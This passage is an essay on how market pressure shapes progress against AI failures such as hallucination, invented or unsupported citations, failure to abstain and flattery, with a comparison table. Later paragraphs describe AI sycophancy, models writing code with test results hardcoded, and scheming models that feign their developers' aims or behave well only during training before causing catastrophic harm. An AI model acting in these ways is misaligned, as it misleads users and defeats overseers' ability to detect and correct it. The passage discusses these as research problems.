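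Some features of hallucination made it easier for companies to work on. It happened often, so companies had many examples to study and users met it early. Users could also see some of the errors. Checking an answer against a known fact takes so little compute that a company can do it millions of times, in training as well as testing. The next table compares several failures on these conditions. The entries under "Do customers notice?" and "Cheap to check?" are judgments, while the progress entries come from results described earlier.

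| Failure | Do customers notice? | Cheap to check? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong short fact | Often | Yes | Large with search |
| Invented source | If they look it up | Yes | Large: 6–7% of claims on HalluHard's research questions with search |
| Guessing instead of abstaining | Only when the guess is wrong | Yes, if the answer is known | Uneven: 4% to 69% of misses among leading models in 2026 |
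| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Only if they read it | Less so | Slower: 30–52% of claims on the same questions with search |
| Flattery | Rarely, and some enjoy it | Partly | OpenAI began rewarding GPT-5 for less of it |

Models improved more slowly at abstaining even though abstention is easy to check, so an easy test isn't enough if customers prefer a lucky guess to "I don't know". Tim Sanders, a G2 executive, told Axios that a reasoning model like o3 will hallucinate more because "it's going to take more swings at the plate". More attempts can produce more right answers, but customers benefit less from them if they can't tell which answers are right.

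Progress on abstention was also easy to lose, as GPT-5.2's answers about missing images showed. Business customers notice at once when a model ignores their format instructions, but they may take months to notice an invented number in the right format.

Progress on unsupported citations lagged for a different reason. To check a citation, customers have to open the source and understand it, which takes almost as much work as doing the task without AI. A real link also makes an answer look more reliable, so customers may check it less. HalluHard's judge usually agreed with human annotators, so companies may now be able to automate much of this checking. For commercial pressure to work, though, customers would still have to ask for better citations or see published scores.

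### Failures that customers cannot see

Specialists can spot some failures that customers can't, such as citations to real but irrelevant sources and legal briefs that leave out a strong argument. The fall in hallucination rates gives some grounds for optimism that these failures will become less common too, provided that somebody builds a test and publishes the results. A commercial tester, an academic or a grant recipient could do this, so the argument for outside funding is strongest where nobody would otherwise pay for the test.

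Flattery is harder for commercial pressure to reduce, because customers may like it. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training models to satisfy users didn't fix hallucinations and instead taught models to flatter people. That overstates the case, since training from human ratings did make InstructGPT more truthful. But the results on sycophancy support the worry that pleasing users can conflict with telling them the truth. In 2021 Evans proposed testing this directly by training a model to write text that earns clicks or "Likes" and measuring the effect on its truthfulness.

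Market pressure would be weakest against a model that deliberately hid its failures, because customers can't complain about failures they don't notice. In an exchange in *ceselder's Shortform*, on LessWrong, one side argues that work on making models follow instructions is already commercially useful, because customers don't want a model that leaks personal data or writes code with the expected test results typed in. The other side partly agrees but makes an exception for research on models' internal workings and on preventing scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

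Cotra discusses an extreme version, in which a model behaves well during training because it knows it is being trained, then causes catastrophic harm later. LeCun's iterative refinement depends on failures that people notice and survive, so it offers little protection against such a failure. Cotra hoped that smaller versions of this behaviour would appear first, giving researchers time to study them. She worried that if researchers left the problem until later, companies would do only the minimum needed to sell products.

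Even for less dramatic failures, outsiders may lack the evidence to build a test. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* points out that only companies hold the records of how their models answer real users. It proposes giving independent researchers standardised access to those records, with legal protection for the companies that provide it. Without that access, outsiders may be unable to find failures that show up only across thousands of conversations.
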